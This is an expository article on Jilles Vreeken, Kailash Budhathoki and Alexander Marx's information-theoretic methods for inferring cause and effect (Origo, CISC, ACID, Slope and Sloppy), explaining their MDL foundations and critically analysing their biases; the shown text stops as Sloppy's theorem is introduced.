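# Jilles Vreeken's information-theoretic methods for telling cause from effect

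## Why should the shorter description point from cause to effect?

Causal discovery is the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to find which variables cause which, using data that didn't come from a controlled experiment. Its smallest problem is to decide, for two dependent variables X and Y, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The computer scientist Jilles Vreeken and two doctoral students, Kailash Budhathoki and Alexander Marx, use compression to decide. They describe the data once as X followed by Y given X, and once as Y followed by X given Y, and take the direction with the shorter description, in bits, as the causal one.

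CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists Vreeken as head of its Exploratory Data Analysis group. Budhathoki and Marx received their doctorates from Saarland University in 2020 and 2021, respectively. Their collaboration with Vreeken produced four methods: Origo for binary data, which first appeared in 2016; CISC for discrete data and Slope for continuous data, both from 2017; and Sloppy, the successor to Slope, from 2019. The methods count bits in different ways but share the same argument for counting them, most of which comes from Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, two researchers in Tübingen.

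### One distribution, two factorisations

In an example that Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, use, X is the altitude of a city and Y its temperature. Everyone knows which is the cause: lifting a city into the air would cool it, and turning on the heating in every house would not lower its altitude. The difficulty is to get that answer out of two columns of numbers. By the definition of conditional probability,

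P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

Any joint distribution of X and Y that can arise when X causes Y can also arise when Y causes X. Older methods of causal discovery find directions by testing for conditional independence, which means checking whether X still carries information about Y once another variable is known. With only two variables, there is no other variable to condition on. The graphs X→Y and Y→X are "Markov equivalent", meaning that they imply the same independences, so these tests cannot distinguish them.

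Adding noise to the model is not enough to tell cause from effect. Mooij, Stegle and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic latent variable models for distinguishing between cause and effect*, point out that if Y is a function of X and noise independent of X, one can always construct another function that gives X from Y and a second noise term independent of Y. Choosing between the two directions therefore requires an assumption about how causes produce effects, and that assumption has to come from outside the data.

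X and Y can also depend on each other because a third variable, Z, causes both. All four methods exclude this case by assuming *causal sufficiency*, which means that no hidden variable causes both X and Y. The problem is then to choose between X causing Y and Y causing X. The assumption is strong for observational data, where hidden common causes are the standard worry.

### Shared information and the algorithmic Markov condition

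The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x of zeros and ones is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and halt. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million, because no program does much better than listing them. The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x as input. From these comes the *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings,

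I(x : y) = K(y) − K(y | x∗) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where x∗ stands for the shortest program for x. It is the number of bits one saves in describing y if one already has the shortest description of x. Two strings are algorithmically independent if the saving is zero. Equations of this kind hold only up to an additive constant, which depends on the choice of universal computer and not on the strings.

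Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, built a theory of causation on this quantity. They argue that if two objects share a significant amount of algorithmic information, then one has influenced the other or something else has influenced both. A long common pattern is not enough, because it may contain little information. If two people independently write down the same thousand binary digits of π, someone who doesn't recognize the digits may suspect collusion. But a short program can print them, so the mutual information is small and coincidence is a fair explanation.

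Under the ordinary causal Markov condition, a variable, given its direct causes, is statistically independent of everything it does not affect. Janzing and Schölkopf's *algorithmic Markov condition* replaces statistical independence with algorithmic independence. Equivalently, the complexity of all the objects together is the sum of the complexities of each object given the shortest description of its direct causes. They derive the condition from a model of nature as computation, in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an independent input that acts as noise.

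For two strings and the arrow x→y, the condition requires that K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x∗). But this equation is true of any two strings whatever, and so is its mirror image:

K(x) + K(y | x∗) = K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y∗).

This is the symmetry of information. Because of it, as Marx and Vreeken explain, the algorithmic Markov condition leaves X→Y and Y→X just as indistinguishable as the statistical one did. The rule for choosing a direction therefore needs a further postulate, though papers on the methods often attribute the rule to the Markov condition itself. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (Budhathoki and Vreeken, 2017), *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (Marx and Vreeken, 2017) and *Identifiability of Cause and Effect using Regularized Regression* (Marx and Vreeken, 2019) all do this.

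### Independence of cause and mechanism

The further postulate concerns distributions instead of strings of data. The complexity K(P) of a distribution P is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities to any precision one asks for. The postulate, *independence of cause and mechanism*, is then that if X causes Y,

I(P(X) : P(Y | X)) = 0.

When X causes Y, P(Y | X) is the mechanism that turns values of the cause into values of the effect. Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits x-values and a machine that converts each into a y-value. P(X) describes the source and P(Y | X) describes the machine. If the two descriptions had much in common, that would need a causal explanation, such as one engineer having designed both. Without such a link, we should expect no resemblance.

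In *Origo*, Budhathoki and Vreeken illustrate the postulate with a solar cell. The radiation that reaches the cell is the cause, and the electricity the cell generates is the effect. Moving the cell into the shade or tilting it changes P(cause), but a given amount of radiation still yields the same power. Fitting a more efficient cell changes P(effect | cause) but not the incoming radiation. In the other direction, it is hard to find an action that changes only one of P(effect) and P(cause | effect), because each depends on both the radiation and the cell.

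The example makes the postulate plausible but doesn't quite establish it. It shows that one can *change* the cause and the mechanism separately, whereas the postulate is that *describing* them separately takes no more space than describing them together. Two things that one can adjust independently may still happen to resemble each other.

A worked example of Janzing and Schölkopf's comes closer to the point. Let X be a fair coin with values −1 and 1, and let Y follow a normal distribution with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. Describing P(X) costs next to nothing, and describing P(Y | X) takes the three numbers μ, λ and σ. Now go the other way. P(Y) is a distribution with two humps, and it takes the same three numbers to say where the humps are and how wide. P(X | Y) is an S-shaped curve, giving the probability that X = 1 for each value of Y. Its midpoint is μ and its steepness depends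 on λ/σ². If μ, λ and σ are unrelated to one another, the totals are

- for X→Y: K(μ) + K(λ) + K(σ);
- for Y→X: K(μ) + K(λ) + K(σ) + K(μ) + K(λ/σ²).

The reverse description encodes μ and λ/σ² twice. If we set the midpoint and steepness of the curve without regard to the humps, the joint distribution no longer consists of two normal distributions side by side. So if Y were the cause, the curve would have to match the humps by accident.

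### From the postulate to a rule

The general rule follows in four steps.

1. Suppose that X causes Y. By the postulate P(X) and P(Y | X) share no information, so describing them separately wastes nothing, and K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) equals the complexity of the pair.
2. The pair and the joint distribution carry the same information, since multiplying the two parts gives P(X, Y), and summing and dividing recovers them. Hence K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) = K(P(X, Y)).
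3. P(Y) and P(X | Y) also give the joint distribution when multiplied. A program for the one, a program for the other and an instruction to multiply therefore make up a program for P(X, Y), and the shortest such program cannot be longer. Hence K(P(X, Y)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).
4. Therefore K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

Mooij and colleagues stated this as a theorem, which they found implicit in Janzing and Schölkopf's work. The mathematics is elementary, and step 1 contains all the causal content. Step 3 holds whichever variable is the cause.

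The theorem gives an inequality whose two sides may be equal. The gap between them is the algorithmic mutual information between P(Y) and P(X | Y), so using the rule also requires assuming that these two are dependent. They usually should be, but Marx and Vreeken note that independence can hold in both directions if the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the reverse description is at most twice as long as the causal one, and they construct a case that reaches this limit. One random string of n bits fixes P(X) and another fixes P(Y | X), so the causal description takes 2n bits. P(Y) and P(X | Y) each depend on both strings, so the reverse description takes 4n bits.

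Another problem is that nobody knows the size of the constant. A fixed constant eventually stops mattering as distributions grow more complex, but for a particular pair of fairly simple distributions it could be larger than the whole gap. Janzing and Schölkopf concede that "equal up to a constant" has no clear meaning for fixed objects in real life, and they leave open how much shared information should count as dependence.

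The postulate is a claim about nature that does not follow from any theorem of information theory. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) still lists it as a basic assumption behind causal discovery from observations. One argument for it comes from physics. In *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015) postulate that a system's initial state shares no algorithmic information with the law that governs it, provided that whoever prepared the state had no knowledge of the law. This implies that the complexity of the state cannot decrease in a closed system with reversible dynamics, which is a version of the second law of thermodynamics. The independence of cause and mechanism also follows if one treats the cause as an initial state and the effect as a final one, given a suitably independent environment.

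The proviso about preparation may not always hold. Mooij and colleagues note that evolution may have tuned biological mechanisms to the inputs they receive, in which case the postulate fails. The same is true of designed things. This makes the solar cell a slightly awkward example, since engineers design cells with sunlight in mind.

### From Kolmogorov complexity to description length

Even if we accept the postulate, nobody can apply the rule directly, because no algorithm computes K. To show that a program is the shortest one for x, one must rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever, and Alan Turing proved, in his work on the halting problem, that no general procedure can tell which. Lossless compression gives upper bounds on K, but comparing two upper bounds does not show which quantity is smaller. The rule also refers to the true distributions, and a researcher has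 only a sample. The true probabilities may not even be computable. For example, a coin can come up heads with a probability that no program can calculate, in which case its distribution has infinite complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a limited accuracy, but admit that they remain somewhat uneasy about the whole notion.

The *minimum description length* principle, or MDL, gets round both obstacles by replacing the set of all programs with a chosen class of models, and the true distribution with the data. To compare models of the data D, one gives each model M a total length in bits,

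L(M) + L(D | M),

and prefers the model with the lowest total. The term L(M) counts the bits it takes to state the model, and L(D | M) counts those it takes to state the data with the model's help. This is a *two-part code*. If the model is a list of probabilities for k categories, L(M) is the cost of writing down the list. L(D | M) is then the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the model assigns to the data, so that each observation with probability 1/8 costs three bits. A more elaborate model shortens the second part and lengthens the first, which discourages overfitting. How many bits L(M) comes to depends partly on an arbitrary choice of encoding, and CISC for that reason uses a one-part code, whose length is called stochastic complexity.

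With description lengths in the place of Kolmogorov complexities, the rule behind the methods is to compare

L(X) + L(Y | X) with L(Y) + L(X | Y).

We infer that X causes Y if the first total is smaller, and that Y causes X if the second is smaller. If the totals are equal or differ by less than some threshold, we make no decision. The size of the difference measures confidence in the inference. In a two-part code, each of the four terms includes the length of a model as well as the length of the data. Janzing and Schölkopf had already sketched a similar rule in 2008, though they doubted whether it could be derived from the algorithmic Markov condition.

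The comparison relies on causal sufficiency, the assumption that there is no hidden common cause, because none of its possible outcomes represents one. Janzing and Schölkopf construct a case in which a hidden variable Z produces both observed variables. A description that includes Z takes n bits, while the description in each direction takes 2n bits. A method that compares only the two directions would find a tie in this case. In less symmetrical cases, it could well report that one variable causes the other when neither does.

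The main rival approach, the *additive noise model*, assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause, Y = f(X) + N. It infers X→Y when such a function exists from X to Y but not from Y to X. Under this model, the causal direction is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would be enough to determine it if the assumptions hold, for linear functions with non-Gaussian noise and in a broad range of other settings that Marx and Vreeken cite.

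## How do Origo and CISC decide for binary and discrete data?

Vreeken's first score for causal direction, Ergo (2015), was a ratio instead of a total. It compares K(Y | X)/K(Y) with K(X | Y)/K(X). Each ratio is the share of one variable's complexity that remains once the other variable is known. Ergo infers that X causes Y if the share for Y is smaller, and the reverse if the share for X is smaller.

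The ratio has a bias. Budhathoki and Vreeken note that Ergo favours the direction from the more complex side to the simpler one, and the symmetry of information explains why. If I is the algorithmic mutual information of X and Y, then, up to small constants,

K(Y | X)/K(Y) = 1 − I/K(Y) and K(X | Y)/K(X) = 1 − I/K(X).

If the shared information I is positive, the simpler variable always has the smaller ratio, so Ergo infers that it is the effect. For example, if X takes 1,000 bits to describe, Y takes 100, and they share 50, the ratio is 0.5 for Y and 0.95 for X. Ergo then infers X→Y, regardless of what the shared bits describe.

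In *Causal Inference by Compression*, Budhathoki and Vreeken (2016) introduced Origo, which replaces the ratio with the total description length in each direction, so neither side gains an advantage merely for being complex. True Kolmogorov complexities would give equal totals, so any gap Origo finds must come from the limits of its models, which makes the choice of models important.

### Origo: one decision tree per column

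Origo works on tables of zeros and ones. X and Y can each be a single column or a group of columns, such as a set of symptoms and a set of diagnoses. Origo adapts Pack, a compressor that Tatti and Vreeken published in 2008 for finding patterns in binary data.

Each column gets a decision tree. At every inner node, the tree splits the rows according to whether some other column holds a 1 or a 0. Each leaf gives the probability of a 1 among the rows that end up there. For a column Xᵢ with tree Tᵢ, the data cost

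L(Xᵢ | Tᵢ) = −Σ n(v, l) · log P(Xᵢ = v | l),

where the sum runs over the leaves l and the values v = 0 and 1, and n(v, l) is the number of rows in leaf l with value v. The tree itself also costs bits. An inner node takes one bit to mark it as an inner node and log m bits to name one of the m columns. A leaf takes one bit plus log R(2, r) bits for its probability, where r is the number of rows in the leaf and R is a quantity that also appears in CISC, explained below.

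In a table of six columns and 5,000 rows, for example, a split that divides the rows equally adds about ten bits to the tree. The split is worth making if it shortens the description of the column by more than that, and even a weak dependence between that column and the one used for the split is enough.

Origo searches for trees greedily. Every column starts with a single leaf. Origo then tries each possible split of each leaf, makes the one that saves the most bits, and repeats until no split saves any. It rejects splits that would create a cycle, such as column 1 depending on column 2 and column 2 on column 1, because nobody could then decode the table. A greedy search can miss the shortest description, and the excess length may be greater in one direction than in the other.

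Origo represents causal direction by restricting the splits. In the model for X→Y, the trees for Y's columns may split on columns of both X and Y, but the trees for X's columns may split only on columns of X. The model for Y→X swaps these roles. Origo runs the search once under each restriction and infers the direction with the smaller total.

Budhathoki and Vreeken also offer a proof that Pack's score is a valid measure of information for causal inference, provided that decision trees can represent the mechanism. One step assumes that the length for two sets of columns X and Y together equals L(X) + L(Y | X), which is hard to reconcile with Origo. If that held for any two sets, it would also hold with X and Y exchanged, so L(X) + L(Y | X) would always equal L(Y) + L(X | Y) and Origo could never decide.

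Budhathoki and Vreeken first tested Origo on synthetic data, generating tables of 5,000 rows and averaging over 500 pairs in most settings. They put X's columns before Y's, gave each column a random decision tree that could split only on earlier columns, and drew the rows from those trees. With three columns on each side, accuracy rose towards 90% as they made the dependence stronger. When there was no dependence, Origo correctly made no decision.

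Origo also did much better than Ergo when one side had one column and the other had three. In a test with five columns on one side and one to ten on the other, its lead over Ergo grew with the imbalance, as expected from Ergo's bias. The other competitor was DC, a method by Liu and Chan that uses distance correlation to measure how strongly P(X) and P(Y | X) depend on each other. DC did about as well as random guessing in the test of one column against three.

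These conditions suited Origo, since the data came from the same kind of trees that it fits. The tests show that it can usually recover the direction when its assumptions hold, but not how well it does when the mechanism has some other form. Even here, it got roughly one pair in ten wrong at the strongest dependence. Budhathoki and Vreeken point out that the reverse model can occasionally be better by chance.

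In another test, they shuffled one table 500 times, keeping its row and column totals. The gap between the two directions was 75.8 bits in the original and close to zero in every shuffled version. So for Origo a large gap requires real dependence between the columns, but the test doesn't show that the gap indicates the correct causal direction.

### CISC and stochastic complexity

CISC, short for "causal inference by stochastic complexity", takes two variables that can each have any finite number of values. Its one-part code is the *normalised maximum likelihood* code.

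The code starts from the highest probability that any model in the class gives to each data set. Over all possible data sets, these probabilities add up to more than 1, because the best-fitting model varies from one data set to another. Dividing each of them by their sum, R, gives a proper probability distribution. The *stochastic complexity* S of a data set is the negative logarithm of its probability under this distribution.

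Two rows of a variable with values 0 and 1 can form four data sets: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A model that always produces 0 gives 00 a probability of 1, and a model that always produces 1 does the same for 11. The best model for 01 or 10 is a fair coin, which gives each a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities sum to 2.5, so the code for 00 takes log 2.5 = 1.32 bits and the code for 01 takes 3.32 bits.

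For every data set, the code is therefore exactly log R bits longer than it would be under the best model chosen in hindsight. Stochastic complexity is optimal in the sense that no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. The term log R, called the *parametric complexity*, measures how well the model class can fit arbitrary data, so it penalizes flexibility.

CISC uses the class of multinomial distributions, in which each of the m values has a probability of its own. If value j occurs hⱼ times in n rows, the formula that Budhathoki and Vreeken give is

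S(X) = n log n − Σⱼ hⱼ log hⱼ + log R(m, n),

where

R(m, n) = Σ n!/(h₁! ⋯ hₘ!) · Πⱼ (hⱼ/n)^hⱼ,

and the sum in R runs over all ways of dividing n rows among m values. The first two terms of S(X) measure the fit and the last is the penalty. To get S(Y | X), CISC groups the rows by their value of X, computes the stochastic complexity of Y in each group, and adds up the results. It then compares S(X) + S(Y | X) with S(Y) + S(X | Y).

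Budhathoki and Vreeken tested CISC on additive-noise data, Y = f(X) + N. They drew X from seven families of distributions, including the uniform, geometric and Poisson, and chose f and the range of the noise at random. For each family, they generated 1,000 pairs with 1,000 points each. In all but one family, CISC matched or beat both of its competitors, DC and discrete regression (DR). DR, a method by Peters and colleagues, fits an additive noise model to discrete data. It was also fairly accurate but took hours on large samples, where CISC took seconds.

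They credit CISC's success on families other than the multinomial to the optimality of the code. That seems doubtful, because a multinomial can assign any probabilities to a finite set of values and so already includes distributions such as the uniform and binomial. More importantly, the optimality concerns the length of one description, while CISC infers the causal direction from the difference between two total lengths.

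### What drives CISC's verdict

We can work out that difference from the formulas. Let X have m values and Y have ℓ, and let h(x), h(y) and h(x, y) be the number of rows with a given value of X, of Y, and of both. The fit terms for X→Y are

n log n − Σ h(x) log h(x) + Σ h(x) log h(x) − Σ h(x, y) log h(x, y).

The two middle terms cancel, leaving n log n − Σ h(x, y) log h(x, y). This expression treats X and Y alike, so the fit for Y→X is the same. Only the penalties can differ:

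- for X→Y: log R(m, n) + Σ log R(ℓ, h(x)), summed over the values of X;
- for Y→X: log R(ℓ, n) + Σ log R(m, h(y)), summed over the values of Y.

Neither line contains h(x, y). The penalties depend on how many values each variable has and how often each value occurs, but not on which values of X occur with which values of Y.

Consider four rows with X = 0, 0, 1, 1 and Y = a, a, b, c.

| | X→Y | Y→X |
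|---|---|---|
| Fit | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Penalty for the cause | log R(2, 4) = 1.69 | log R(3, 4) = 2.85 |
| Penalties for the effect, by group | 2.17 + 2.17 | 1.32 + 1 + 1 |
| Total penalty | 6.03 | 6.17 |

CISC infers X→Y by 0.15 bits. If we reorder Y to a, b, a, c, X gives less information about Y. The fit rises to 8 bits in both directions, but the penalties don't change, so CISC still infers X→Y by 0.15 bits. With a larger table, we could shuffle Y until it was independent of X, and CISC would still infer the same direction with the same confidence. Origo's gap, however, disappeared when Budhathoki and Vreeken shuffled the table.

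For two binary variables, these formulas always make the less balanced variable the cause. If a disease affects one person in a hundred and an exposure affects thirty in a hundred, CISC infers that the disease causes the exposure. Origo has the same problem with a single binary column on each side if the split is worth making in both directions, because its leaves carry the same penalties. More data doesn't help CISC much. For large n, log R(m, n) grows like (m − 1)/2 · log n, so the total penalty in each direction grows like (mℓ − 1)/2 · log n. If the proportions stay fixed, these growing terms cancel and the difference between the two directions approaches a constant.

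The postulate concerns what P(Y) and P(X | Y) have in common, and a score that ignores how the values pair up cannot detect that. This holds even if the marginal counts contain causal information, as in Janzing and Schölkopf's example of a coin and a normal distribution, where P(Y) had two humps because of the mechanism that produced it.

This derivation assumes that the penalty in each group uses Y's full set of ℓ values, even if some of them don't occur in the group. Budhathoki writes the formula this way in his doctoral thesis, *Causal Inference on Discrete Data* (2020). But in his code for CISC (Budhathoki, 2017), *cisc/cisc.py* adds up the groups without passing on the full number of values, so *cisc/sc.py* counts only the values present in each group. With this count, the penalties depend on the pairing. For the four original rows, they come to 3.01 bits for X→Y and 2.85 for Y→X, which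 reverses the verdict.

In another version, Budhathoki (2017) weights each group by its share of the rows, which favors X→Y by 1.5 bits. The fit terms no longer cancel, but the result is no longer a code length, because it counts only half the bits for a group with half the rows.

In *Accurate Causal Inference on Discrete Data* (2018), Budhathoki and Vreeken described CISC's conditional score as the *expected* stochastic complexity of Y given a value of X, which is the weighted version. They explained that this weighting makes the conditional scores so small that S(X) and S(Y) largely determine the result, so CISC favours the variable with fewer values as the cause. This is correct for most of their synthetic data, where the effect has more values than the cause. CISC did very poorly on the negative binomial family, where the cause usually has more values.

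This explanation differs from the one based on cancelling fit terms, but in both, CISC's decision depends on the two variables taken separately. The two versions of CISC can disagree on real data. In the 2018 paper, CISC correctly infers that the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, affects its length, diameter and height, and that a family's socio-economic status affects a pupil's test score. In the thesis, CISC gets all four wrong, probably because the formula changed.

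The claims for CISC also became more modest. The conference version, *MDL for Causal Inference on Discrete Data* (Budhathoki and Vreeken, 2017), says in its abstract that CISC "provably maintains the key aspects of the ideal". In the thesis, Budhathoki writes that there is no theoretical guarantee that the causal direction has the smaller total.

### ACID: a return to additive noise

The 2018 paper introduced a replacement, ACID, which gives up the multinomial table for P(Y | X) and assumes an additive noise model instead. ACID looks for a function f that makes the residual N_Y = Y − f(X) as predictable as possible, and a function g that does the same for N_X = X − g(Y). It infers that X causes Y if

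H(X) + H(N_Y) < H(Y) + H(N_X),

where H is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits per observation under the best code for a distribution.

The proof uses the fact that, once X is known, learning Y is the same as learning N_Y, so H(X) + H(N_Y | X) equals the joint entropy H(X, Y). If X causes Y through additive noise, N_Y is independent of X, so H(X) + H(N_Y) also equals H(X, Y). In the other direction, H(Y) + H(N_X | Y) equals H(X, Y) too, but if N_X depends on Y, then H(N_X) is larger than H(N_X | Y), so H(Y) + H(N_X) is larger than H(X, Y).

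Here too the joint entropy cancels, but this leaves the dependence between each residual and its supposed cause, which does change with how X and Y are paired. ACID also benefits from a result by Peters and colleagues that the causal direction is generally identifiable for discrete additive noise models.

To find f, ACID first maps each value of X to the value of Y that most often occurs with it. It then changes the mapping for one value of X at a time, keeping any change that lowers the entropy of the residual. This search can end in a local optimum. In synthetic tests with 1,000 pairs per family, Budhathoki and Vreeken report an accuracy of 99 to 100% for every family, including the negative binomial. As with Origo, the data came from the model that the method assumes. They also kept only pairs in which the noise ranges for different values of X did not overlap, so that the direction was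 identifiable.

A more telling case is a set of medical records for 225 horses. One variable is the state of the abdomen, which has five values, and the other is whether the horse had a surgical lesion. Budhathoki and Vreeken take the first to be a cause of the second, and ACID infers the same direction. CISC inferred the opposite direction with a gap of 85.73 bits, so a large gap did not indicate a reliable answer here.

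ACID, like DR, relies on regression, which is not ideal for categorical variables. This was one of Budhathoki and Vreeken's objections to DR when they proposed CISC. Subtracting f(X) from Y makes sense for test scores, but for categories such as male, female and infant the result depends on arbitrary number codes. ACID also departs from minimum description length, because its score leaves out the function's complexity. If every value of X occurs only once, f can reproduce Y exactly and leave no residual. In his thesis, Budhathoki reduces this risk with CRISP, a variant that replaces the entropies with stochastic complexities and so penalises residuals that take many different values. He still expects every such method to do worse when the variables have far more values than there are rows.

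## How do Slope and Sloppy use regression for continuous data?

Slope applies regression to continuous measurements such as altitude and temperature. It fits one curve that predicts Y from X and another that predicts X from Y, then counts the bits needed to describe each curve and its errors. Sloppy also fits two curves, but it replaces the bit count with a simpler score for which Marx and Vreeken could prove a theorem.

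### What Slope counts

Slope first rescales both variables to run from 0 to 1. To describe Y given X, it tries several types of function (linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential, reciprocal and logarithmic), fits each by least squares, and keeps the one with the shortest description. A few bits name the type. Each parameter costs bits according to its value: under the formula that Marx and Vreeken use, 0.1 takes about 23 bits and 0.5 about 26. The rest of the description covers the residuals. Slope encodes them with a normal distribution of mean zero, whose standard deviation σ it estimates from the residuals themselves. For n points, this takes

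(n/2) · log(2πeσ²) − n log τ

bits, where τ is the resolution of Y, the smallest non-zero gap between two of its values. The supposed cause gets a uniform code, in which every value is equally likely, so L(X) = −n log τ for the resolution of X.

The resolutions drop out of the comparison. The total for X→Y contains one resolution term for X, from the uniform code, and one for Y, from the residuals. The total for Y→X contains the same two terms with their roles exchanged. If f predicts Y with residual spread σ_Y, and g predicts X with residual spread σ_X, then

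L(X→Y) − L(Y→X) = n log(σ_Y/σ_X) + L(f) − L(g).

The method therefore compares only L(Y | X) with L(X | Y), each without its resolution term. With 1,000 points and residual spreads of 0.10 for Y and 0.11 for X, the errors take about 138 fewer bits (1,000 · log₂ 1.1) to encode for X→Y. An extra parameter that takes 25 bits shortens the total description if it narrows the residuals by 2%, so in large samples the bits for the errors usually matter much more than the bits for the functions.

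The complexity of P(cause), one of the two things the postulate is about, no longer affects the result, but the separate distributions of X and Y still do, through the rescaling. Suppose a straight line fits best in both directions, and let ρ be the correlation. The residual variance is then 1 − ρ² times the variance of the variable being predicted. Since this factor is the same in both directions, Slope takes the variable with the larger variance after rescaling as the cause, apart from small differences in parameter costs. One extreme value of Y can change the answer, because it stretches Y's range, and rescaling then squeezes the other values together and makes Y look more like the effect.

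Differential entropy h, the continuous counterpart of Shannon entropy, satisfies h(X) + h(Y | X) = h(Y) + h(X | Y). So with a perfect code for both conditional distributions, Slope would infer X→Y exactly when h(X) is larger than h(Y), that is, when X is spread more evenly over its range than Y. IGCI, a competing method from Janzing's group, compares such entropies directly.

### Local functions for repeated values

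A single curve makes one prediction for each value of X. If X takes only a few values, many rows share a value of X but differ in Y, and the curve leaves this variation in the residuals. To describe it, Slope can add *local functions*. For a repeated value of X, it sorts the matching Y values, assigns them evenly spaced positions on a fixed interval, and fits a function from position to Y. If the Y values are themselves about evenly spaced, a straight line fits them almost without error. Slope keeps a local function only if it shortens the total description, and all local functions must be of the same type.

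The sorting makes this description look shorter than it is. Decoding it gives the Y values for each X in ascending order, but not the row each one belongs to. Restoring the order of 25 values takes log₂(25!), or about 84 bits, which Slope does not count. Even if the order of the rows is irrelevant, ignoring it saves the same number of bits in both directions, while Slope counts the saving only where values repeat. This favours the variable with more repeated values as the cause.

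In the longer journal version, *Telling Cause from Effect by Local and Global Regression*, Marx and Vreeken tested whether local functions overfit. They drew 1,000 points from a linear function with Gaussian noise and varied the number of distinct X values. With 75 or more values, Slope added no local functions. With 40, or about 25 points per value, it consistently began to add them. They conclude that Slope is, if anything, conservative. But the true model was always a single line with noise, so the local functions added at 40 values described only sorted noise.

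### When is a gap large enough?

To compare pairs of different sizes, Slope divides the gap by the cost of describing the variables separately:

C = |L(X→Y) − L(Y→X)| / (L(X) + L(Y)).

In a test on cubic functions, the average confidence score barely changed between 100 and 1,000 data points, whereas IGCI's confidence rose with sample size.

Marx and Vreeken also offer two significance tests, both based on the *no-hypercompression inequality*. This states that if data come from a given distribution, the probability that any other code describes them in at least k fewer bits than that distribution's own code is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The first test takes the direction with the longer description as the null hypothesis and sets k to the gap between the two description lengths. They prefer the second, stricter test, in which the null hypothesis has a description length halfway between the two, so k is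 half the gap. A gap of 138 bits then gives a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁹.

That test rejects the null hypothesis more easily in large samples, because a constant advantage per point adds up over more points. The second test therefore rescales L(X) + L(Y) to a fixed total of b bits, which makes k = C · b/2. For a total of 1,000 bits and a significance level of 0.05, the confidence C must exceed −2 log₂(0.05)/1,000 = 0.00864.

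The resolution affects C, although it cancels out of the verdict. For the 138-bit gap in the earlier example, if both variables are recorded in steps of 0.001, L(X) + L(Y) is about 19,900 bits and C is 0.0069, which is not significant. In steps of 0.01, the sum is about 13,300 bits and C is 0.0104, which is significant. Rounding the measurements could therefore make the same gap significant.

A significant result is evidence against the distribution behind the longer code, but not evidence that the shorter code has the causal direction right, since real data may have neither a uniformly distributed cause nor Gaussian residuals.

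### Synthetic tests and Sloper

Marx and Vreeken generated X from uniform, near-Gaussian, binomial and Poisson distributions, and Y from linear, cubic and reciprocal functions with three kinds of noise. Slope got 100% of the pairs right in most settings, about as many as IGCI. The exception was linear functions with near-Gaussian X, where its accuracy fell to as low as 65%. This may be because the correlation cancels, which leaves the variances of the rescaled variables to compare. Adding noise to a uniform variable gives it tails, so the effect has a smaller variance than the cause after rescaling. Adding noise to a bell-shaped variable gives another bell shape, so the two variances are similar.

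Slope can fit all three types of function. To test it on functions it cannot fit exactly, Marx and Vreeken used simulated pairs from Mooij and colleagues, in which the functions are random smooth curves. They measured the area under the accuracy curve, which averages the accuracy over all decision rates, from the most confident pairs alone to the whole set. Slope's area was about 50%, no better than guessing.

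Sloper extends Slope by allowing several basis functions to be added together, as in Y = a + bX + c log X. It tries all 255 combinations of eight basis functions and keeps the one with the shortest description. Its area under the curve was 75% on the standard set, 77% on nearly Gaussian data and 96% on data with little noise. Whether the method works at all can thus depend on the choice of functions. Neither method came with a proof that it would find the right direction. Marx (2021) acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery*, that Slope was criticized for this.

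### Why the causal direction can have the smaller error

The starting point for such a proof came from Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors*. Their method, RECI, predicts each variable from the other and infers the direction with the smaller mean squared error. They write the effect as φ(X) + αN, where φ(x) is the average effect when the cause equals x, N is the noise, and α sets the noise level. Both variables are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As α goes to zero,

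(error in predicting the cause) / (error in predicting the effect) → ∫ w(x)/φ′(x)² dx,

where φ′ is the slope of φ and w(x) is the density of the cause at x times the variance of the noise there. The noise is scaled so that w integrates to 1.

The formula holds because, when we predict the cause from the effect, a small disturbance in the effect becomes an error 1/φ′ times as large in the cause. Errors therefore grow where the slope of φ is below 1 and shrink where it is above 1. If φ has slope 1/2 on one half of its range and 3/2 on the other, with the corner smoothed, and w is uniform, squared errors are multiplied by 4 on the flatter half and by 4/9 on the steeper half. On average, predicting the cause then gives a squared error 2.2 times as large as predicting the effect.

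For this to hold in general, the slope must be uncorrelated with w. The average slope weighted by w is then 1, and because 1/t² is convex, the weighted average of 1/φ′² is at least 1, with equality only if the slope is constant. The requirement that the slope be uncorrelated with w is related to the independence of cause and mechanism. Blöbaum and colleagues call it the essential assumption that creates the asymmetry, but grant that its justification is not obvious. If it fails, RECI can pick the wrong direction, as it does in the example when 90% of the weight lies on the steep half and the ratio is 0.9 · 4/9 + 0.1 · 4 = 0.8.

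In practice, RECI also needs functions of the right complexity. A curve with enough parameters can fit the noise and make the error small in either direction, so Marx and Vreeken added a penalty for parameters.

### Sloppy and its theorem

The score that Sloppy uses for X→Y has the form

S(Y | X) = γ(mean squared error) + λ(number of non-zero parameters),

where γ and λ can be any strictly increasing functions. Two standard criteria for choosing statistical models have this form. With k parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is n log(error) + 2k, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is n log(error) + k log n. Sloppy finds the curve with the lowest score in each direction and infers the direction whose score is lower. The theorem behind it rests on four assumptions:

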